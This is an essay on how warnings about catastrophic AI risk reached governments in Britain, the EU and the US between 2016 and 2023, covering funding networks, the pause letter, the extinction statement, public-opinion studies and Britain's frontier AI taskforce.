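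### The sentence in Britain's AI strategy

In September 2021 the Office for Artificial Intelligence published the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*. Its three goals were more AI discoveries in Britain, more economic growth from AI, and the world's most trusted and "pro-innovation" system of governance. Near the end, the government promised to take seriously the danger of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it could bring to Britain and the world. It acknowledged that AGI might sound like science fiction, but described concern about AI safety as "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

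That page also links to a 2016 magazine article in which Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, who later led research on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, defended worrying about existential risk from AI. The link suggests that the drafters had read the article.

The government also made promises, listed last among ten actions on governance. The Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks", including whether the state had enough technical expertise. Officials would work with the security services, the military and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. These commitments came five years after the Obama White House set such concerns aside, and they had no budget.

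Catastrophic risk was still a small part of the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy. *Innovation and opportunity* (Kazim, Almeida and colleagues, 2021) describes the strategy mainly as a signal of the government's vision, and rightly says that it put innovation and opportunity first. Ministers restated their 2018 view that general rules for AI would be inappropriate at that stage, but promised a white paper that would reconsider that view.

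No public document identifies who wrote the AGI sentence, but there are several plausible sources. The UK Government thanked its AI Council, a panel from business, universities and the public sector, for a central role in gathering evidence. Three months before the strategy came out, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had published *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks that Ord co-wrote, and admirers of the think tank credit the report with the passage. Phillips's account shows that the prime minister's advisers had also been hearing warnings, but he doesn't mention the strategy. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the strategy in a joint statement, called for money to support it in the coming spending review, and offered their centres' help, but did not claim to have written any of it.

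The timing rules out some explanations. ChatGPT's release was still fourteen months away, no AI system had caused a disaster, and Musk and Hawking had given their warnings years earlier. Advisers with access to the drafters are still the most likely explanation, though nobody can say which adviser it was.

### A footnote in Brussels

The European Commission heard the concern earlier. In June 2018 it appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write ethics guidelines for AI. The members included Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico conference, and the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Metzinger's task, shared with a colleague from the retailer Zalando, was to propose "red lines", things Europe should never do with AI.

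Metzinger wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that his proposed red lines had included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and AI that people can no longer understand or control. He said that members from industry, along with others who wanted a more positive document, had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". In its draft of December 2018, the group referred to "critical concerns" instead and admitted that its experts disagreed about how serious these were. A paragraph on the long term mentioned artificial consciousness and AGI that improves itself without supervision.

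The final guidelines of April 2019 kept a weaker version of the paragraph. The experts moved AGI and superintelligence into a footnote and added that many people thought them unrealistic. They still recommended regular assessment, since the potential impact was high and the future uncertain. Metzinger, who has written about the ethics of creating conscious machines, probably helped write the original, and Tallinn would have had reason to support it, but neither is on record as its author. Metzinger complained that the guidelines ignored long-term risks. The AI Act that the Commission proposed two years later contained nothing about losing control of AGI.

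Tallinn had a seat and a vote in this group, which was better access than the Cambridge centre usually had in London. The result was only a footnote, because other members had equal access and wanted the opposite.

### Georgetown, the White House and RAND

In Washington the money is easier to trace. The main source is a 2023 investigation by the news outlet Politico, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. These are the grants for which Politico gave figures:

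| Recipient | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for safety work | 2017 | $30 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million |
| First Horizon fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million |
| RAND, for research on AI risk | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
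| RAND, for biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |

CSET thus received $97 million, nearly all its funding, before ChatGPT existed. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had previously run the research agency of the US intelligence services. He already thought reducing the risk of human extinction was important, and had published an academic paper on it in 2007. He left CSET for the Biden White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security, and in July 2022 became head of RAND, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government. RAND's two grants came after ChatGPT, so they can't have influenced what the government did earlier.

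A career like this shows who had access to decisions, but not what the person used it for. CSET's spokesperson told Politico that the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and that some of its staff concentrated on present harms. The administration justified its most important AI measure of the period, the October 2022 limits on exporting advanced chips to China, by citing China's military and its human rights abuses. In the same month the White House science office, where Matheny had worked, published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination, privacy and other harms from systems already in use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, later called the concern with cataclysmic AI "speculative science fiction". The office had evidently employed people from both camps, and the Blueprint reflected the priorities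 of Venkatasubramanian's.

### What federal documents were about

Schiff's study of 63 federal AI documents, about 2,300 pages in all, gives a baseline for the years when CSET was starting up. Schiff recorded the problems, proposed solutions and events in each paragraph, and how officials presented AI. Innovation was the dominant frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. The problem officials mentioned most often was the danger of missing out on AI's benefits.

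Schiff notes that the concerns of people like Hawking and Musk are "hardly present" in the documents. Wrongful arrests, biased hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars had received heavy press coverage, but only 10 documents mentioned any such event or a protest, while 40 cited events such as technical breakthroughs or foreign military advances. Officials said little about either present or future harms when they explained why AI needed a policy, so a preference for present harms doesn't fully explain why they neglected warnings about future ones.

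Schiff sets out the study's limits. It covers official documents, almost all from the executive branch, and leaves out hearings and private meetings, where an adviser's influence might show first. It stops in 2020, before Matheny joined the White House, and one person coded all the documents. The study also found that officials often invoked the public, but when they proposed in detail whom to involve, they specified experts from government and industry. This finding may matter more for later events, because a small, well-funded group of experts can more easily get its concerns onto an agenda that experts dominate.

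### An act about every kind of catastrophe

Congress first required an assessment of catastrophic risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which was not about AI. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. Congress attached it to the annual defence bill, which Biden signed on 23 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release.

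The act defines an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess these risks, and to do so again every ten years. These risks include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and threats from emerging technologies. As in Ord's evidence to the Lords, AI was included as part of a larger class of risks, so it did not need a separate majority.

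A research centre that RAND runs for the department published the assessment in October 2024. It covered six hazards, one of which was AI. The researchers judged that AI could make several of the others worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, and could leave humans with less control over their own affairs. They also stressed how uncertain the risk was.

Portman, who had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, and Peters are the documented sponsors, but the congressional record doesn't show who gave them the idea. The homeland security department had used RAND's centre for years before Matheny came to run RAND, and Congress had ordered the study before Open Philanthropy made either of its two grants to the organisation. This timing weakens the suspicion that Matheny's position and the grants invite about RAND's authorship.

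### The Horizon fellows and the quarrel about them

Few congressional staff understand AI, and outside organisations have long lent Congress people who do. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work in federal offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, used this arrangement. By October 2023, Politico reported, it was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other Horizon fellows worked in the departments of defence, homeland security and state.

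Critics made two charges, the first about money. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an AI company, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. In September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps govern the company, and he left that December. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships "a conflict of interest", arguing that the AI industry was placing its own people where they might write the rules for it.

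The other criticism was that the fellows would draw attention away from more urgent problems. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that they would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would focus on AI only once, so a focus on extinction would leave no chance to deal with anything else.

Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said the foundation had played no active part in selecting or placing them, and called it misguided to think that money motivated its funders or grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesperson, said it had strict rules against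 funders influencing its conclusions, and that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on security, complained to VentureBeat of Politico's "conspiratorial tone". He said effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field was likely to have met some.

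The replies address the concern about financial gain better than the concern about policy influence. If Moskovitz keeps his promise, he won't grow richer from rules that help Anthropic. But Stretton also objected to fellows working on any subject where their funder has a specific policy interest, and a foundation that wants Congress to address catastrophic AI risk has such an interest whether or not it profits. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. The reference to a shared interest is in some tension with the denial of screening, though it doesn't prove that anyone was turned away for disagreeing.

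The placements alone don't show how much influence the fellows had. Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office declined to say whether its fellow was helping with his plan to license AI companies. Senators tend to take an AI fellow because they already care about AI. Heinrich, for example, had founded the AI caucus with Portman three years before Horizon existed.

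The clearest documented attempt to change policy came from RAND. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of another policy network. He told them he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the draft was unfinished. Staff therefore had the proposal before the best-known endorsements, the extinction statement and Altman's call for licensing in the Senate. No licensing law followed. RAND may have had more success with the executive branch, since The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* says RAND heavily shaped Biden's executive order.

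Some people think the network had influence more by making existential risk from AI a familiar concern than through particular proposals. An anonymous researcher in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* said that constant repetition led much of Washington to take that risk as a given. This is plausible but very hard to test. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, went further and blamed Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI. His evidence, according to Fortune, was that 83 per cent of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways, including press freedom, for that gap to show the effect of one foundation.

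Supporters and critics agreed that the network had provided expertise the government lacked. Zwetsloot said he would prefer government offices to have permanent experts on staff, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Few offices had any in early 2023, when senators suddenly wanted someone to explain language models. Horizon could supply a fellow whose salary the office didn't have to pay.

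## The expert statements of spring 2023 and what they changed

For some months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people argued mostly about cheating in schools, the chatbot's invented facts and office jobs. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored near the bottom. Microsoft researchers who had tried an early version wrote that it showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. In 2016 officials had put off the question of catastrophe because such AI looked decades away, a reason that was now harder to defend. By the end of May, AI researchers had publicly warned of the danger in an open letter, a resignation and a one-sentence statement.

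### The pause letter

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. The institute also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track the most capable systems and large stocks of computing power, and fund safety research. Its reasons included propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilisation.

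More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The signatories of the 2015 letter had asked only for research, but this one contained a concrete demand, and most critics attacked that demand.

Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates declined to sign because he didn't think asking one group to pause would solve anything. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter virtue signalling. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that six months was far too short and that the pause should be indefinite. There was no agreed way to tell whether an unfinished model was "more powerful than GPT-4", although the institute suggested in a follow-up document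 using the amount of training computation as a proxy.

No leading laboratory paused, and the signatures also caused trouble. In the first days the list included false names, among them Xi Jinping's, and Yann LeCun had to deny having signed. Musk, a signatory, had registered a new AI company that same month, so critics could say he wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up.

On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published a reply to the letter. They distanced themselves from its more alarmist passages but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules for the most capable general-purpose models and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a summit. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, cited the letter when it urged governments to carry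 out the recommendation on AI ethics that its members had adopted in 2021. Both the parliamentarians and UNESCO used the letter to promote work they had already begun.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the letter, had left Google after a decade and that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton was 75 and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and LeCun. He explained that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

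Hinton had once expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to outdo people, but he no longer believed it would take that long. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly, which human brains cannot do. He told Reuters that a pause was unrealistic, but the threat was close enough to justify putting a lot of resources into learning how to control such systems.

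Hinton's change of mind was unusually strong testimony, although he offered no new experiment and one scientist's revised opinion is weak evidence about the future. He had no company to promote, he had given up a post in order to speak, and he was revising his own forecast in the direction that reflected worst on his career. In 2016 MPs had listened to the averages from expert surveys and turned to other matters. A minister or a newspaper could use a named man's admission that he had been wrong much more easily than a survey average.

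### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May. The signatories declared in a single sentence that the world should treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a letter because more people could agree with it. The centre wrote in a short preamble that experts still found it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make this easier. The sentence therefore gives no date by which the danger might arrive and no account of how it would come about. A signatory who feared engineered viruses and one who feared a disobedient superintelligence could both sign it. The signatories also compared AI with two dangers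 that governments already accept responsibility for, so they were asking governments to take on one more.

Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which included more than 100 AI professors. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, though none of them had backed the pause. Gates, who had turned down the pause letter in April, signed the statement in May. A few politicians signed too, including US Representative Ted Lieu and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, continued to dismiss the danger.

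The Statement was harder to dismiss than the pause letter because it proposed no specific policy, so rejecting it meant rejecting the concern itself. A minister could agree with every worry in the letter and still refuse a pause, on the grounds that nobody could enforce it or that China would not join in. An opponent of the Statement had to argue either that the risk was too small to deserve priority, against two of the most cited scientists in the field, or that the signatories didn't mean what they said. Many critics doubted the signatories' sincerity, pointing out that the company heads were still building the systems they warned about. That criticism fits Altman better than Hinton, who had just left the industry.

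To reach agreement, the signatories left out any specific request. The 2015 letter had the same weakness, and governments did very little with it. By May 2023, though, officials in several capitals already had plans for AI, and a sentence about priorities could help the plans that dealt with safety.

### The objections of AI ethics researchers

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the Future of Life Institute cited in the letter's first footnote. They replied through the DAIR Institute, which Gebru had founded. According to Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), they called for attention to concrete harms that were already happening.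 They wanted companies to disclose their training data, and they objected to language about powerful "digital minds" because it made the machines look responsible for companies' choices.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collected the arguments on each side. Ethics researchers complained that people worried about extinction put numbers on catastrophes without evidence, drew a false parallel with nuclear weapons, and rarely described how AI would cause extinction. The people raising these worries were mostly well-off, highly educated, white and male, and critics objected that they were free to worry about extinction because lesser harms from AI would seldom reach them. Critics also argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, a claim that researchers have since tested.

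Safety researchers replied that their critics had no sound argument for dismissing the possibility of uncontrollable AI. They argued that capabilities were growing unpredictably and that nobody knew how to make sure a powerful system's goals were compatible with people's. They resented it when critics used phrases such as "spicy autocorrect" and judged all future systems by the current product.

It is fair to criticize the 22-word statement for leaving out mechanisms, but less fair to criticize its signatories for this, since several had described mechanisms at length elsewhere. The charge of hype looks weakest in hindsight, because later models could do far more than GPT-4. The criticism about who was speaking still stands, but it concerns whose interests the signatories might overlook and cannot show that they were wrong about the risk.

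Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel stems from a disagreement over probability. One side expects that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while the other thinks the chance of this is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. Each side's judgements about urgency and funding follow from its view of that risk. Yet both sides doubted that the companies would police themselves, and they supported many of the same rules. A government that wanted to regulate AI could have found expert backing from either group, so the choice to emphasise catastrophe needs further explanation.

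### What governments had already begun

A good deal of official work on AI was under way before 30 May:

- The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. On 11 May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses.
- In January 2023 the US standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which Congress had ordered.
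- On 11 April China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI, and the US Commerce Department asked for comments on how to audit AI systems.
- On 13 April Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced that he was working on a framework for AI legislation.
- On 24 April Britain announced £100 million for its taskforce.
- On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.
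- On 20 May the leaders of the G7 countries, meeting in Hiroshima, agreed to start joint talks on generative AI.

Most of this work concerned AI in general, and some of it had nothing to do with catastrophe. But the most extreme concerns had also reached at least one head of government. Rishi Sunak discussed existential threats with AI company heads in Downing Street on 24 May, six days before the Statement was published. Those executives signed the Statement and may well have known about it when they met him, so the earlier date doesn't prove that the meeting and the Statement were independent.

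Several leaders then cited the Statement or its argument:

- Within a day or so, Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this".
- On 12 June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world must take their warnings seriously.
- On 13 September von der Leyen read the sentence out in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, similar to the one on climate change.
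- On 26 October Sunak quoted it in the speech in which he announced Britain's AI Safety Institute.

The White House was more guarded. When reporters asked about the Statement, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, did not mention extinction. She replied that AI was among the most powerful technologies of the time and that seizing its opportunities required dealing with its risks first.

These are mostly speeches, the lowest of the four degrees of uptake. Sunak's October speech also announced an institute, but the taskforce it grew from already had its funding in April, before the Statement. The Statement seems to have given leaders a respectable authority to cite for things they or their officials were already inclined to do. This still mattered, because a prime minister who warned of human extinction on his own account would have risked ridicule, as the MPs who joked about *The Terminator*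 in 2016 knew. After 30 May he could say he was repeating what leading scientists had told him.

The pause letter has a more personal link to policy through Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who signed it. In June the UK government made him chair of its AI taskforce. He had written in the *Financial Times* in April about his fears over the race to build AGI, so ministers knew his views when they appointed him. The appointment is better evidence of what ministers wanted by June than of the letter's effect on them.

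### What gets a legislator's attention

Studies of lawmakers help somewhat in judging whether expert warnings work, although the most relevant ones predate ChatGPT. In a field experiment with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff emailed 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy. Some received expert information, others a story, and a control group only general material about the organisation. The researchers also varied whether the message presented AI as an ethical question or as one of economic and technological competition. They measured engagement by whether legislators followed links to policy resources or showed interest in a webinar.

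Stories and expert information each raised legislators' engagement by roughly 30 per cent over the control group, and legislators responded about equally to the ethical and the economic message. This is surprising for a technical subject, where one might expect lawmakers to want facts above all. Legislators who open a link may still not vote for a law, and none of the messages in the experiment discussed extinction. Still, the result suggests why news of Hinton's departure spread so widely, since it combined an expert's judgement with the story of a man who had turned against his own invention.

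The other question is whether legislators followed the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI to 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to sort the messages by whether they dealt with innovation, ethics or geopolitical competition, then looked at how the weekly totals moved together.

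When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its normal week-to-week variation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI than their weekly average of 6.7. That is an increase of 22.4 per cent. Influence in the other direction was tiny, at 2.4 per cent. A similar rise in *New York Times* coverage went with 13.1 per cent more tweets from Congress. The pattern depended on the subject:

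| Public tweets about | Associated rise in Congress's tweets on the same theme | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | Yes |
| Innovation | 20.2% | Yes |
| Ethics | 13.1% | No |
| Geopolitical competition | 3.7% | No |

Schiff ran a second model in which the public, Congress and the newspaper could influence one another with a delay of up to two weeks, and got much the same results. Public attention accounted for about 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI.

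Over the same three years, ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of what members of Congress tweeted about AI. Among the public it rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Members must have picked up most of their interest elsewhere, perhaps from the press, where interest was also growing, or from academics and campaigners. Catastrophic risk was even further from ordinary voters' concerns than bias was, so voters probably didn't bring it to Congress.

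The study is limited because people who use the hashtag #AI are not representative of Americans, and because some other event could have prompted both them and Congress to respond in the same week. Schiff did not measure talk of catastrophe separately and notes that a safety frame became popular only later. ChatGPT also gave the public a direct experience of AI that it had lacked in 2019, which may have changed whether the public leads Congress or follows it.

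### Experts without politicians in Sweden

In Sweden, experts debated AI while politicians stayed out of it. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to late October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, 74 of which were really about it. Three academics read these 74 and judged whether the main argument concerned a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential), a short-term risk, or no risk.

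Only 11 articles dealt with long-term risk, while 31 dealt with short-term risk and 32 with neither. Academics wrote eight of the 11, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. Politicians wrote none of them, and usually left risk out when they wrote about AI. The number of articles jumped after ChatGPT's release, but most of the growth was in articles on short-term risk. The academic warning was also narrow. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles, and the computer scientists in the sample never made long-term risk their main argument.

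The study did not examine parliamentary business, and opinion pages are a poor measure of what a parliament is doing. Swedish politicians could also leave the matter to the EU, which was already negotiating the AI Act. One of the researchers had co-written an article in the sample, under a headline to the effect that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, so a colleague coded it. Even so, Swedish newspapers had reported the same international statements as British ones, and prominent Swedish scholars were warning about extinction. Max Tegmark, who led the campaign for a pause, is Swedish. If expert warnings were enough to move politicians, Swedish politicians should have shown more sign of it.

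### The public before and after

Americans became more worried about AI in 2023. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent were more concerned than excited about its growing use in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and 52 per cent in August 2023. The polls covered every kind of concern, and they are too far apart to separate the effect of the expert statements from that of ChatGPT. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-May, 61 per cent of Americans agreed that AI could threaten the future of humanity. The Statement can't have caused that majority because it came out two weeks later, though the pause letter and Hinton's warnings may have contributed.

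Many people evidently accepted in polls that AI could cause human extinction without worrying much about it. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which 9 per cent of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. In the same survey, 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

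For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. Climate change came first with 58 per cent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42 per cent and pandemics with 37 per cent. AI was named by 9 per cent, about the same as natural disasters. The order matched that of a 2023 YouGov poll that used a different method. Most respondents did not rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war, although the government had done so, as the Statement's signatories had asked, and had hosted a world summit on AI safety a year earlier.

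Search data also support this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the Statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

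### Extinction as a campaign message

Campaigners have since tested whether warnings of extinction can get people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public on AI. The team wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Forcing a choice avoids the usual problem that people rate everything as important.

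Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked only fourth of six.

Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy message could lower the average, as happened with mental health. The respondents chose between sentences on a screen, and nobody checked what they did afterwards. A separate Seismic survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025 supports the broader finding that AI ranks low among the problems people consider important. When pollsters asked about AI specifically, 60 per cent were concerned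 about its effect on relationships and 57 per cent about jobs.

A British trial came closer to measuring behaviour. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, described its plan in a Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. It would randomly assign people to read about different harms from AI, then record what they said they would do and whether they took a real step such as signing a petition. The finished trial of March 2026 had 3,467 British adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. These scores are relative, not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which suggests that people will support regulation when asked, even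 if warning them about extinction is a poor way to ask.

It is less clear why messages about extinction do so badly. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience, but their tests compared themes and did not isolate any of these causes. If people were avoiding thoughts of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have failed, yet those did better. Social Change Lab's research also found, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. People may be willing to consider mass death if they can picture who would cause it and with what. If so, the public is more receptive to warnings about catastrophic misuse than about loss of control, although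 the experts of 2023 had put both under the word "extinction".

Protests against AI have been small. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a writer from Social Change Lab described resistance to AI as scattered and local, with no equivalent of the climate movement to connect it. Britain's largest AI protest up to that point took place in London in February 2026, with a crowd that Transformer put at about 300. Many protesters talked about data centres, water or the theft of artists' work.

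This evidence makes it very unlikely that public opinion put catastrophic risk on government agendas in 2023. No movement was demanding action, and few voters ranked the danger highly. Governments took it up after hearing from scientists, company heads and advisers. The message tests are only indirect evidence for this, since they measure what persuaded ordinary people in 2025 and 2026. A warning that doesn't get people to sign a petition could still persuade a prime minister who discusses it with the scientist who wrote it.

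The public probably influenced policy less directly. Voters had discovered ChatGPT, more of them were uneasy about AI, and a politician who promised to make it safe had little risk of losing their support. That unease could have supported a law on deepfakes or jobs as easily as an institute for testing frontier models, so whoever was advising ministers at the time had a lot of room to shape the response.

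## Britain: from a light-touch white paper to a safety institute

In early 2023, British ministers planned to leave AI to existing regulators. By November they had hosted an international summit on the dangers of frontier AI and set up the first government institute to test it. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the institute and summit as a response to fears, after ChatGPT's release, that light-touch rules would not be enough. This is broadly right, but the government committed the money before settling on its purpose.

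### The white paper

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March. The white paper set out three aims: economic growth, public trust in AI, and a stronger position for Britain as a global leader in the technology. The government would create no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators would apply principles such as fairness and transparency to AI in their own fields and at their own discretion. Ministers expected to give them a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles once Parliament had time.

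Ministers illustrated the risks with six hypothetical cases, none of them close to a catastrophe. In one, a lender's biased software offered people worse terms because of their race. In another, a chatbot recommended a dangerous activity it had found online, and the user was hurt. The other four involved faked pornography, eavesdropping household devices, disinformation and phishing.

The white paper proposed a new central function to look for dangers across the whole economy, including unlikely but very damaging events such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence or AI biosecurity risks". A Cambridge researcher quoted in CSER's response called this encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on it.

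The white paper came out a week after the pause letter, but departments take months to draft and agree such documents, so the passage was probably not a reaction to the letter. It more likely came from the 2021 AI strategy's promise to assess long-term risks. By the end of March 2023, the British government had twice mentioned catastrophic risk and twice promised to assess it, but had not funded anyone to do so.

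### A taskforce looking for a purpose

The government had announced a taskforce on foundation models on 13 March, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, in a review of foreign and defence policy. On 24 April it gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. Ministers based it on the group that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. They wanted it to build "sovereign" British capability in large models and bring them into public services. They also wanted the models to be safe, but in April the money was mostly meant to help Britain catch up.

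Between these two announcements, Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups and co-wrote a well-known annual report on the field. He argued that a few companies were racing towards a technology they didn't know how to control, and that governments should slow them down. He suggested moving the riskiest research into a secure, jointly run facility, a little like the particle physics laboratory CERN. He was pessimistic that this would happen, and thought governments would probably act only after a catastrophe. Nine weeks after the essay appeared, the British government made him chair of the taskforce.

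Hogarth changed the taskforce's purpose. He later wrote that when he arrived in June the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Hogarth recruited more from universities and AI companies and had them test whether models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. By September the government had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. The £100 million therefore shouldn't count as evidence that ministers had put catastrophic risk on their decision agenda in April. They did so sometime between then and the end of the summer.

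### Downing Street, 24 May

During that period, Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement afterwards, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as voluntary safety measures and international cooperation on regulation.

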